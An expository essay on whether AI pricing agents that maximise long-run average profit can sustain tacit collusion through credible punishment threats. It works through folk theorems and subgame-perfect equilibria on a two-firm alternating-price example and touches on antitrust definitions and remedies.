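# Credible punishment threats and tacit collusion among AI agents with long-run average rewards

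## Two pricing agents, long-run averages and tacit collusion

Tacit collusion occurs when competitors keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because each would punish a rival for cutting its price. A firm that undercuts its rival wins customers at once, but if the rival then cuts its own price and keeps it low for long enough, the first firm earns less than if it had left its price alone. Firms that expect this response from one another can keep prices high without communicating. Economists have worked on this theory since the 1960s and 1970s, with human managers in mind. Companies now use software to set prices, which raises the question of whether programs that learn from their own profits and their rivals' prices can collude in the same way.

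Such software is common. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites estimates that algorithms helped price about a third of Amazon's roughly 1,600 best-selling products in 2015, and that over 130 companies offered pricing software by 2021. There is also some field evidence that it affects prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins in local duopolies rose by 28% once both stations had adopted such software, while prices in local monopolies did not change. Since the rise required both stations to use an algorithm, it suggests that the interaction between the algorithms matters, but it does not show what kind of interaction it is.

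Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is above the equilibrium price of a market in which the firms meet only once, regardless of what keeps it there. Punishment is one possible cause, and a small example shows exactly how it could sustain such a price.

### Two firms taking turns

Firms A and B sell competing products, and each can set a high or a low price. A sets its price in one period, B sets its price in the next, and they continue to alternate. Each price stays in force until the firm that set it moves again. In every period, each firm earns 2 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one price is low, the firm charging it earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

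Suppose first that the firms meet once and set prices simultaneously, so that they face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival charges, a firm earns one unit more by pricing low (3 instead of 2 if the rival prices high, 1 instead of 0 if the rival prices low). Both firms therefore price low and earn 1, which is the competitive outcome, although each would earn 2 if both priced high.

Having the firms take turns setting prices is a modelling choice that affects the results. Real sellers seldom change prices at the same instant. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports simulations in which high prices were very sensitive to staggered updating when the algorithms did not react to the rival's price. Reward-and-punishment behaviour was much more robust, at least when each algorithm could respond to the rival's current price, as each firm can in this example.

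When a firm is about to move, the only part of the market's current state it needs to know is its rival's price, since its own price is about to change. This gives four situations. In the table, A's profit comes first in each pair.

| Situation | Who moves, facing what | Mover prices high | Mover prices low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-high | A, facing a high price | (2, 2), then B-high | (3, 0), then B-low |
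| A-low | A, facing a low price | (0, 3), then B-high | (1, 1), then B-low |
| B-high | B, facing a high price | (2, 2), then A-high | (0, 3), then A-low |
| B-low | B, facing a low price | (3, 0), then A-high | (1, 1), then A-low |

This game is a graph with four vertices and eight arrows, and the firms' play is an infinite walk through it. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) study games of exactly this form in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*. In these games, the graph is finite, each vertex belongs to one player, at least one arrow leaves every vertex, and each arrow carries a reward for every player. All players see the whole graph and every move.

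A *play* is an infinite path through the graph, and a *history* is a finite one. If both firms always price high, the play alternates between A-high and B-high forever. A firm's *strategy* specifies which arrow the firm takes after every history that ends at one of its vertices. It therefore includes instructions for histories that never occur if both firms keep to the plan, and a threat consists of these instructions.

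For now, we need only three strategies. A firm can always price low, always price high, or price high until either firm prices low and then price low forever. Economists call the third strategy a grim trigger.

### What an average leaves out

Each firm, in this theory, cares about its *mean payoff*: its average profit per period as the number of periods goes to infinity. If $r_i(k)$ is firm $i$'s profit in period $k$, its mean payoff is

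$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_i(k).$$

The definition uses the limit inferior because the running average may not converge. For example, if the firms alternate between spells of high and low prices, each twice as long as the one before, the running average swings forever between about 4/3 and 5/3, and each firm's mean payoff is the lower value. If a play eventually repeats a fixed cycle, the mean payoff is the average over that cycle.

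No finite stretch of play can change the long-run average, and most of the later theory depends on this property. Take two plays that differ in their first $k$ periods and then continue identically. Profits lie between 0 and 3, so the two totals never differ by more than $3k$, and the two averages after $n$ further periods differ by less than $3k/n$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows. Brice and colleagues call this prefix-independence. In the running example, a price war of a thousand periods costs each firm a thousand units. This lowers the average over a million periods by 0.001 but leaves the long-run average unchanged.

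The same is true of the temptation to undercut. If A undercuts once and B does not respond, A's low price stands for two periods and earns 3 in each, which adds two units to A's total profit but nothing to its long-run average. An agent with these preferences therefore gains only from deviations that continue forever or keep recurring.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Two firms that always price low are in equilibrium, with a mean payoff of 1 each, because a firm that raised its price would earn nothing while its price was high. Two firms that always price high are not in equilibrium, because either could earn 3 per period by switching permanently to the low price. Two firms that both play grim trigger are in equilibrium, with a mean payoff of 2 each. If A cuts its price, it earns 3 in that period, but B then prices low from its next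 move on. A earns at most 1 in each period after that, so its average falls from 2 to at most 1.

Most of economics *discounts* long-run profit instead of averaging it, so that a profit $t$ periods away counts only $\delta^t$ times as much as one today, for some $\delta$ below one. The first period therefore always affects the total. If we scale profits so that a steady profit of 2 is worth 2, undercutting a grim trigger is worth $3(1-\delta) + \delta = 3 - 2\delta$, which is more than 2 whenever $\delta$ is below one half. Firms undercut if they are impatient enough, so whether the high price survives depends on $\delta$, which an outsider can rarely observe and which long-run averages do not involve.

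Average profit may describe the aim of pricing software better than discounted profit. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trains agents on average profit, mainly because pricing periods are short. With half-hour periods, even a $\delta$ of 0.99 gives a profit one year away a weight of about $10^{-77}$. Pushing $\delta$ closer to one causes numerical trouble in Q-learning, a simple method used in much of this literature, which keeps a table of estimated values for every combination of situation and price. Frick adds that maximising discounted profit is no longer a well-defined problem once a neural network replaces the table. Bichler and colleagues also describe the seller's aim as average profit over time.

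This is decent support for using the long-run average, with a reservation. Frick's agents learn from the amount by which each period's profit exceeds the long-run average, so a one-off gain can still break a tie between two strategies with the same average. The pure mean payoff, an idealisation of very patient agents, has no such tie-breaker, so arguments that rest on a firm being perfectly indifferent to a thousand bad periods deserve some suspicion. Theorists have another reason to accept the idealisation. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) shows that an algorithm can determine which payoffs an equilibrium can deliver when payoffs are averages. For discounted sums, that question is at least as hard as a problem that had long been open when Brice wrote.

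### Two meanings of "collusion"

Somebody who sees only prices cannot tell two firms playing grim trigger from two firms that always price high, because prices stay high forever in both cases. The literature has two definitions of collusion, and whether both pairs are colluding depends on which one is used.

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, counts high prices as collusion only if firms use a reward–punishment scheme, which rewards a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punishes it for departing. High prices that firms obtain by lobbying a government for a price floor, for example, are not collusion. Harrington defines collusion by the causal link between a firm's price today and its rivals' prices tomorrow. The punishment must also be severe enough to deter departures, and credible, meaning that it would be in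 the punishers' interest to carry it out. By this definition, the firms playing grim trigger collude, but the firms that always charge high prices do not.

Under the outcome-based definition, only prices count, so both pairs of firms collude. Bichler and colleagues present this definition alongside Harrington's and, following Abada and co-authors, adopt it. They define algorithmic collusion as any persistent supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without humans designing them to. The reasoning is that it makes no difference to consumers what sort of rule produced the price they pay.

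There is something to be said for each. The outcome-based definition tracks the harm, and it is far easier to apply. But it puts a stable arrangement and an unstable one under the same name. Each always-high firm forgoes a unit of profit in every period, and one competent software update would end the arrangement. Calvano and colleagues, whose 2020 simulations with Q-learning set off much of the current debate, took Harrington's side for this reason. As den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, point out, they wanted to separate high prices that form an equilibrium from high prices that result from a failure to optimise. (Den Boer and colleagues doubt that the simulations manage it.)

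The definitions can also disagree when prices are low. Suppose two firms play grim trigger, starting from high prices, and one cuts its price once by accident. Prices then stay low forever, although both firms still follow the rule that had kept them high. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) shows that such cases are not unusual. It lists all 101 equilibria of a small pricing game with three prices and classifies each by the outcome to which the largest connected part of its possible states leads. That outcome is competitive in 28 equilibria, but 27 of these also contain a higher price sustained by the threat of permanently low prices.

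A harder case is an equilibrium with high prices and no threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues) describes a market in which one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and ignores its rival, while the other learns the best reply to that distribution. Neither gains by changing its strategy, and both earn a constant fraction of what a monopolist would earn. In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Hartline (2026) objects to the title. Hartline argues that collusion takes at least two sellers, and that the second seller is doing only what any good pricing algorithm would do. The outcome is non-competitive, because it is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game, but only the first seller is responsible for it.

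Hartline is right about the word. The example also shows that we can't infer a threat just because high prices form an equilibrium. Most of the confusion disappears if we use "supracompetitive" to describe the price and reserve "tacit collusion" for prices sustained by punishment.

### Why the choice matters to law and remedies

According to Harrington, American antitrust law does not prohibit collusion that firms reach by watching each other's prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, applies to agreements, and courts look for evidence that the firms communicated. The courts' reasons are practical, since they cannot observe a manager's strategy and no judge can sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react.

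The first of these reasons may not hold for software, because an investigator can in principle read a program's strategy in its code or feed it prices and record its responses. Harrington therefore proposes banning certain pricing algorithms. In a toy market with two prices, the ban would cover any rule that makes a firm's price depend on its rival's last price. (Harrington does not suggest so simple a test for real markets, where firms have legitimate reasons to watch competitors.) The ban would make the grim trigger illegal but would allow a firm to always charge the high price, because it restricts responses to rivals rather than price levels. A law based on the outcome-based definition would prohibit both strategies.

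Lawyers disagree about how much of this needs new law. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that existing US antitrust law covers tacit collusion by algorithms, while Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, sees gaps in the corresponding EU provision, Article 101. Recent US cases mostly concern competitors that share a pricing tool. 何 (2026), in *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*, reported that on 29 July 2026 a federal appeals court found it plausible that Atlantic City casino hotels had broken the Sherman Act by feeding private data on rates and occupancy into one program and allegedly following its advice about 90% of the time. The Justice Department advises companies to know what data go into a pricing tool and where its outputs go, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). Firms A and B, by contrast, share no pricing tool or private data, and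 each simply sees the other's price.

The choice of remedy depends on what keeps prices high, even more than liability does. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) presents CURB, a method that targets punishment threats, which is the right approach if those threats sustain high prices. However, *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) offers evidence that seemingly collusive prices can come from insufficient exploration, meaning that the agents tried too few alternatives while learning. The remedy would then be more exploration, and targeting threats would achieve nothing because there would be none. The mechanism is still an open question. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports Q-learning agents whose prices stay high even though a well-chosen deviation would be profitable.

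### The argument in five premises

Game theory specifies precisely when threats can keep prices high. Its argument for pricing agents has five premises.

1. Agents care only about their long-run average rewards.
2. Every agent sees every departure.
3. After a departure, each agent goes on acting in its own interest.
4. Strategies are fixed, and they may use the whole history.
5. The game is finite, and its rules and payoffs are known.

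*Conclusion:* credible collusion is possible exactly where the theory says it is, and this can be checked.

All five premises hold in the running example by construction, but each could fail in a real market. B can answer a price cut only if it notices one, and a seller that sees only its own sales falling may not know whether a rival or a weak market caused the drop. The third premise makes a threat credible and leads to a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame-perfect. The grim trigger needs little memory, only a record of whether anyone has ever priced low, but it never changes, whereas a learning agent revises its strategy as it goes. On the fifth premise, Bichler and colleagues note that sellers entering a market usually know little about their competitors' costs or about demand.

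The word "checked" in the conclusion can mean two things. It can mean deciding, from a full description of a game, whether the game allows credible collusion at a given level of profit. Brice and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always do this for games with mean payoffs. It can also mean finding out whether two particular agents are enforcing high prices by threat. Analyzing the game cannot show this, because two firms using grim trigger and two firms that always price high play the same game and charge the same prices. To tell them apart, an investigator has to inspect their strategies, or make one firm cut its price and watch how the other responds.

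## What punishment can enforce when any threat is believed

Two firms that play grim trigger each average 2, but other threats can hold firms to other plans, including some that divide the payoffs much less evenly. The *folk theorem* describes everything that threats can sustain. It got its name because game theorists knew the result long before anyone published it, according to *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007). Its simplest version concerns Nash equilibria and assumes that agents would carry out any threat, however much doing so would lower their own payoffs.

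### The folk theorem

An agent's *adversarial value*, also called its minmax or security value, is the most it can secure if all the others try only to hurt it. Threats cannot push an agent's payoff below this value, because the agent always has a strategy that guarantees it. A combination of payoffs, one for each agent, is *feasible* if some joint strategy would produce it, whether or not the agents would want to play it.

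Write $v_i$ for agent $i$'s adversarial value. For long-run averages, the folk theorem states that a feasible combination $(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium exactly when

$$x_i \ge v_i \quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

Agents can sustain such a combination in equilibrium if each follows a schedule of actions that produces it on average, for as long as the others do. If agent $i$ departs from the schedule, all the others switch permanently to actions that hold it down to $v_i$, as in a grim trigger. Agent $i$ may gain for a few periods before the punishment starts, but those periods have no effect on its long-run average, so by departing it gets at most $v_i$, which is no more than it was already getting. Conversely, no equilibrium can give an agent less than $v_i$, since the agent would abandon the schedule and guarantee itself $v_i$.

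Some statements of the theorem require every agent to get strictly more than its adversarial value $v_i$, as in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012). With pure long-run averages, equality is enough, although an agent that gets exactly $v_i$ is indifferent about deviating.

### Feasible payoffs on a graph

If the agents face the same table of payoffs in every round, they can reach any average of its entries by rotating through them. In a game played on a graph, an agent's available moves depend on the current position, so the feasible payoffs are harder to work out.

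A *simple cycle* is a closed path that visits no vertex twice. A long walk through a finite graph keeps returning to vertices it has already visited. If we cut out a simple cycle each time this happens, we split the walk into simple cycles and a leftover path with no more vertices than the graph. The average payoff over a long walk is therefore very nearly a mixture of the cycles' average payoffs, weighted by the time the walk spends on each. These mixtures fill the *convex hull* of the cycles' averages, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

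The agents can also reach every mixture of cycles, provided that each vertex of the graph is reachable from every other. They repeat one cycle for a while, travel to the next, repeat that, and so on, slowly lengthening these spells so that the share of time spent travelling shrinks towards zero. If some moves are irreversible, play eventually settles in one part of the graph, and only the cycles in that part affect the long-run average rewards.

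The limit inferior adds a few more payoffs. Suppose firms A and B take turns charging the lower price, so that their profits are (3, 0) for a spell and then (0, 3). Each spell is longer than all the earlier ones combined, by a factor of 2, then 3, then 4, and so on. At the end of later spells, the firm that has just charged the higher price has an average profit close to zero. The limit inferior is determined by these low points, so both firms have a mean payoff of 0, although together they earn 3 in almost every period. To account for plays like this, Brice and colleagues use an operation called downward sealing. For any finite set of points in the convex hull, it adds the point that gives each agent its smallest payoff in the set. They rely on earlier work for the proof that the sealed hull contains exactly the feasible payoffs.

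### Which plays a Nash equilibrium can produce

An agent's adversarial value can also depend on its position in the graph. We therefore define the adversarial value of each vertex as the most its owner can secure from there against a hostile coalition of all the other agents. Brice and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem in which a play is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium exactly when every agent receives at least the adversarial value of each vertex it owns along the play.

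The proof has the same two halves as before. If the play gave A less than the value of one of A's vertices along it, A could do better by following the play to that vertex and then switching to its safe strategy, since what happened earlier doesn't affect its mean payoff. If the play passes the test, the agents follow it, and if one leaves it at some vertex, the others hold that agent to the value of that vertex from then on. Only one agent moves at each vertex, so the others know whom to punish.

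A vertex constrains equilibrium payoffs even if play visits it only once. Suppose firm A must first choose between entering the market and taking a contract elsewhere that pays 1.5 per period forever. The adversarial value of this opening vertex is at least 1.5, since A can take the contract. Any equilibrium in which A enters must therefore pay it at least 1.5, even though its rival could hold it to less once it was inside.

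*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) notes that every game of this turn-based kind has at least one Nash equilibrium. It also gives examples of games on graphs that have none because the agents move simultaneously.

### The running example

For the game between firms A and B, we need the adversarial values and the cycles.

In a two-sided contest over a mean payoff, each side has a best strategy that depends only on the current vertex. To find A's adversarial value, it is therefore enough to consider the four rules that A could follow without any memory, and to work out the worst that B could do against each:

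- If A always prices low, B's harshest reply is to price low too, which leaves A with 1.
- If A matches B's current price, the harshest reply is again to price low, and A gets 1.
- If A always prices high, B can undercut it forever, and A gets 0.
- If A always picks the opposite of B's price, B can price low forever, and A gets 0 again.

The best of these is 1. This is A's adversarial value at both of its vertices, and by symmetry B's is also 1.

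The graph has six simple cycles, two of which pay the same:

| Vertices on the cycle | What the firms do | Average profit (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| A-high, B-high | Both always price high | (2, 2) |
| A-low, B-low | Both always price low | (1, 1) |
| A-high, B-low | A prices low, B prices high | (3, 0) |
| A-low, B-high | A prices high, B prices low | (0, 3) |
| All four, in either direction | Each firm changes its price at every move | (1.5, 1.5) |

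If we plot A's average profit $x$ against B's average profit $y$, the convex hull of these points is a kite with corners (1, 1), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). Downward sealing fills in the area between the kite and (0, 0). All the points that it adds pay at least one firm less than 1, so here the adjustment makes no difference to the equilibria. The Nash payoffs are the points that satisfy

$$x\ge 1,\qquad y\ge 1,\qquad 2x+y\le 6,\qquad x+2y\le 6.$$

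They fill the polygon with corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5).

The corner (2.5, 1) is an unusual form of collusion in which B always prices high while A alternates between high and low. Over four periods, A earns 2, 2, 3 and 3, and B earns 2, 2, 0 and 0. B can't gain by deviating, because A would then price low forever, which would limit B's average to at most the 1 it already gets.

Firms can sustain the corner (2, 2) with a milder threat than a grim trigger, and they need to remember only the rival's latest price. If each firm matches its rival's current price and both start high, prices stay high. A firm that cuts its price permanently then averages 1, and one that keeps cutting and restoring it averages 1.5, both less than the 2 it gets by keeping its price high. Roth, Balcan and colleagues (2009), in *On the Equilibria of Alternating Move Games*, study two-player games of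 this type, opening with the example of two petrol stations across the street from each other. They show that almost all such games have an equilibrium in which each player reacts only to the other's latest action, without randomising. They also generated 500,000 random games with three actions per player and 100,000 with four, and found such an equilibrium in every one, although a three-action game without one is known to exist.

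Suppose each firm can also sell below cost, so that it loses 1 per period and its rival earns nothing. B can then hold A to 0 by selling below cost forever, so A's adversarial value falls from 1 to 0, and so does B's. The polygon of Nash payoffs grows until its corners are (0, 0), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). It now contains (3, 0), where B charges the high price forever and never earns anything, and (0.5, 0.5), where both firms do worse than under competition. A firm's threat to lose money forever sustains these outcomes. The firm would do better to stop, but a Nash equilibrium doesn't require that it would want to carry out its threat.

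### Collusion and competition are both equilibria

Even the original polygon contains the competitive outcome (1, 1), full collusion (2, 2), and every point on the line between them. The folk theorem therefore does not predict whether two pricing agents will collude. It rules out some outcomes, such as A earning less than 1 in the long run. But it is equally consistent with high and low prices, so citing it does not show that observed high prices result from punishment.

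To predict an outcome, we would need a rule for choosing among the equilibria. Munoz de Cote and Littman regard the abundance of equilibria as a drawback and look for the *egalitarian point*, which maximises the smallest gain any agent makes over its adversarial value. For firms A and B this is (2, 2), where each gains 1. Maximising the product of the two gains, another standard choice, gives the same answer. So a program that searched for a fair equilibrium would settle on full collusion, but only because its designers gave it that selection rule, which other agents may not follow.

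Roth and colleagues instead construct equilibria in which each player uses a strategy that secures its adversarial value, and the others punish any player that departs from its strategy. Firms A and B can each secure this value in two ways, by always pricing low or by matching the rival's price. The outcome is competitive if both always price low, but if both match, prices stay where they started.

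### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

An agent that wanted to use the folk theorem would have to work out a schedule and the punishments to back it up. With two players and a fixed table of payoffs, this is easy. Duke University's *repeated games*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates it with exactly the profits of firms A and B. One computes what each player can guarantee itself, finds a feasible point that gives both at least that much, and has the players rotate through the outcomes that average to this point, with permanent punishment for departing. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turned the folk theorem into an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the table. The strategies it produces need finitely many internal states and have a short description. (According to the Duke slides, they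 are also subgame-perfect, which the simpler recipe does not guarantee.)

Munoz de Cote and Littman extended the method to repeated stochastic games, where each round is itself a game with many steps and random events, such as two robots crossing a grid towards their goals. The players return to the same starting position when a round ends. A round has too many possible strategies to list in a table, so their algorithm treats the two players as one decision-maker that maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, and it adjusts the weights until it approaches the egalitarian point. It needs few adjustments because each one at least halves the area left to search. The algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a chosen small amount by departing from it, because an exact equilibrium can require unlimited numerical precision.

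Adding a third player makes the adversarial values hard to compute if everyone moves simultaneously. Borgs and colleagues proved that even approximating them is then NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve many problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Their proof uses one of these problems, colouring the nodes of a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour.

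Any network of $n$ nodes can be turned into a game with two punishers and a victim. Each punisher names a node and a colour for it, while the victim picks one of the punishers and guesses the node that punisher named. The victim earns 1 if the guess is right, if the punishers give one node two different colours, or if they give two linked nodes the same colour. If the network has a valid colouring, meaning one where linked nodes always have different colours, the punishers can stick to it, choose their nodes at random and hold the victim to an average of $1/n$. If it has none, their colours will sometimes conflict, and the victim can get at least $1/n + 1/(3n^2)$. Anyone who could compute the victim's adversarial value accurately enough could therefore tell whether the network has a valid colouring.

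Borgs and colleagues also showed that finding an equilibrium can be hard even when the adversarial values are known. They start from any two-player game and add a third player, the kibitzer. In each round, the kibitzer picks one of the players and suggests a different action. That player then pays the kibitzer whatever it would have gained by taking the advice, or receives the difference if the advice was bad. All three adversarial values in this game are zero, but the players can hold the kibitzer to zero only by playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which leaves it no good advice to give. Finding an equilibrium of the repeated three-player game is therefore at least as hard as finding one of an arbitrary two-player game played once, a problem for which nobody expects a fast general algorithm. Borgs and colleagues proved this for discounted payoffs, and the result also covers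 approximate equilibria.

They conclude from this that with three or more players, no fast, general-purpose learning rule can be rational in every game, where rational means that using the rule is a best reply when all the others use it. This is a worst-case result and need not constrain sellers in an ordinary market. If we added a third firm to the running example and pricing low were still each firm's best choice in a single round, an equilibrium would be easy to find because all three could just price low.

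How hard equilibria are to compute also depends on the model. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) showed in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* that approximate equilibria become easy to compute if the players have limited computing power and public-key encryption exists. Encryption lets the punishers coordinate their random choices in secret, so they can act like a single opponent.

Taking turns also makes the problem easier, without any cryptography. Punishers who can see the victim's latest move don't need to randomise, and they can follow one fixed plan as though they were a single player. Roth and colleagues used this to compute approximate equilibria for any number of players, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table and in the accuracy required. Each player only has to remember its strategy and who, if anyone, has deviated.

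When Roth and colleagues wrote, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for the exact adversarial values in such games, and the question stayed open until 2026. By October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, included algorithms that were almost that fast. In November, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reported a polynomial-time algorithm for a wider class of two-sided contests, which may also involve chance. This algorithm can compute the exact adversarial value of every vertex in a game like the one between firms A and B.

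## What makes a threat credible when only the long run counts

A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would want to carry out. Brice gives the example of cars that take turns driving through an entrance. If one car goes out of turn, all the others stop and never move again. Nobody gains by jumping the queue under this rule, so taking turns is a Nash equilibrium. But once a car has jumped the queue, the other drivers would do better to drive on, because they also want to reach their destinations. The threat to sell below cost forever has the same weakness.

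In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter kind of equilibrium that excludes such threats. The *subgame* after a history is the game that remains once that history has happened. Strategies form a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* (SPE) if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the agents never reach when they all follow their strategies. A threat specifies what an agent will do in these unreached subgames, so in an SPE no agent can gain by not carrying out its threat if such a subgame is reached. This makes precise Harrington's condition that punishment must be in the punishers' interest.

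Prefix-independence makes the test simpler for mean payoffs, because we need to compare only what each firm would average from a given point on.

### Permanent low prices and copying

Two firms that play grim trigger can face only two kinds of history. If neither firm has ever priced low, each averages 2 by keeping its price high and at most 1 by cutting it. If either firm has priced low, grim trigger requires both to price low forever. A firm that raised its price would then earn nothing instead of 1 for as long as its price was high, and its rival would keep pricing low. Neither firm can gain by departing from its strategy in either case, so the threat of permanently low prices is credible.

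The same threat supports any schedule that gives each firm an average of at least 1. Permanent low pricing holds a firm to its adversarial value of 1, so no punishment could be harsher, and neither firm gains by abandoning it. Every point in the original polygon of Nash payoffs is therefore still the outcome of an SPE, even though requiring credibility rules out some strategies in this market.

One strategy it rules out is copying. Suppose each firm matches its rival's current price, and A cuts its price once. B matches the low price, A then matches B's, and both earn 1 forever. But B could set a high price once instead of matching. It would earn 0 instead of 1 in that period, A would match the high price at its next move, and both firms would earn 2 from then on. B's long-run average would rise from 1 to 2. So B would not want to carry out its threat to match a price cut, although the threat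 does deter A if A believes it.

Copying fails as a credible threat because it is forgiving. If a rival will return to the high price as soon as a firm does, that firm has no reason to stay at the low one. A firm facing a grim trigger cannot restore the high price, so it may as well keep its own price low.

No other rule that depends only on the rival's current price can make the outcome (2, 2) credible. To keep prices high, both firms must answer a high price with a high price. If a firm also answers a low price with a high one, it always prices high, and its rival can earn 3 forever by undercutting it. The only remaining option is for both firms to answer a low price with a low one, which means they are copying each other. A credible threat in this game therefore requires a little more memory, such as the grim trigger's record of whether anyone has ever priced low.

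### How much patience the threat needs

If the firms now discount their profits by a factor $\delta$ per period, undercutting a grim trigger is worth $3-2\delta$ and keeping the price high is worth 2, so the threat deters a cut exactly when $\delta \ge 1/2$. After a cut, pricing low is still the best reply to a rival that always prices low, however impatient the firm is. The grim trigger is therefore subgame-perfect whenever $\delta \ge 1/2$.

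For copying, we can use a shortcut. With discounted profits, strategies are subgame-perfect if no agent can ever gain by departing from them at a single move and then returning to them, as Sorin proves in *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (1992). A firm that copies needs to make only two comparisons:

| Rival's current price | Value of copying it | Value of departing once | Copying is a best reply if |
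|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | $3-2\delta$ | $\delta \ge 1/2$ |
| Low | 1 | $2\delta$ | $\delta \le 1/2$ |

Copying is thus subgame-perfect only if $\delta$ is exactly one half, because firms with a lower $\delta$ are too impatient to keep prices high, and firms with a higher $\delta$ are too patient to keep them low after a cut.

The shortcut does not work for long-run averages, so we have to check departures that go on forever. If two firms always price high, neither can raise its average by cutting its price once, or a million times, and then returning to the high price. But either could raise its average from 2 to 3 by cutting its price permanently.

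*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes a simultaneous-move prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. If $\delta$ is below one half, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every period. At one half, many other equilibria appear at once, including permanent cooperation backed by a grim trigger.

A known final period would remove the threat of punishment, however patient the firms were. The last firm to move would price low, since no punishment could follow. The firm moving just before it would then have nothing to lose by pricing low either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier move. Even a prisoner's dilemma repeated a million times has only one Nash equilibrium outcome, defection in every period, according to lecture slides on repeated games from Ohio State University.

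### Punishments that hurt the punisher

Permanent low pricing is credible because each firm is doing the best it can against a rival that prices low. A firm that sells below cost, however, loses 1 per period. In the Nash equilibrium that pays (3, 0), B keeps its price high only because A would answer any cut by selling below cost forever.

A would not want to carry out that threat, but it could make a temporary one. Suppose it answers B's first cut with 100 periods of pricing below cost, the second with 200, the third with 300, and so on, returning to the low price after each punishment. If B goes back to the high price after being punished, A loses a finite sum and then earns 3 per period again, so its long-run average is still 3. A gains nothing by skipping the punishment, so the threat is credible. B gains a unit or two from each cut, but the punishments grow so long that its long-run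 average is zero even if it keeps cutting.

The same idea works for any number of agents that face the same payoff table in every round. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, proved in the 1970s that subgame-perfect equilibria in such games can sustain every feasible combination of long-run averages that gives each agent at least its adversarial value. This result is known as the *perfect folk theorem*. In *Long-term competition*, Aumann and Shapley (1994) had in mind the rivalry between nations rather than pricing.

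Sorin gives a short proof. All agents follow a schedule. If one of them departs from it in round $n$, the others hold down its payoff until its average payoff since the start of the game is within $1/n$ of what the schedule would give it. Everyone then returns to the schedule. If a punisher fails to do its part, the others ignore the lapse.

If an agent departs from the plan only finitely many times, its total gains and losses are finite, so its long-run average is still the planned one. If it keeps departing forever, the punishments repeatedly bring its running average back down to the planned level plus a margin that shrinks to zero. Its mean payoff is the limit inferior of this running average, so it cannot exceed the planned one. Each punishment also reduces the punishers' payoffs by only a finite amount, which disappears from their long-run averages.

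In repeated games with long-run averages, requiring threats to be credible does not exclude any Nash equilibrium payoffs, including those that leave every firm worse off than under competition. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) states a version of this theorem in which every subgame leads to the planned payoffs and every agent's strategy is computable, so programs can carry the strategies out. The credibility requirement can be more restrictive in games on graphs, because agents may be unable to return to the plan after a punishment. Finding the credible outcomes then requires a tool called the negotiation function.

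This is a weak sense of "credible". A firm that sells below cost for 300 periods is merely indifferent to doing so, because no finite loss changes its long-run average. It also has to believe that its rival will return to the plan. If B kept cutting its price, A would spend ever longer stretches below cost, and its average would fall to −1. A firm that always prices low avoids this risk, because it is sure of at least 1 whatever its rival does. That guarantee is a much better reason than indifference to expect real agents to carry out a threat.

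### When finite losses count

The indifference disappears if agents compare streams of profit slightly differently, using the *overtaking criterion*. An agent then prefers one stream to another if the first stream's running total is eventually always ahead by at least some fixed amount. In an example from the Ohio State University slides, a stream of −1, then 2, then zeros forever beats a stream of zeros, although both have a long-run average of zero. A punisher with these preferences cares about the losses it takes when punishing, so the others must threaten to punish it if it refuses to punish.

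The way agents evaluate long-run payoffs can affect whether credibility matters. In *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames*, Rubinstein studied equilibria in which no group of agents can gain by deviating together. He found that requiring these equilibria to be credible did not change the set of payoffs under long-run averages, but he gave an example where credibility matters under the overtaking criterion.

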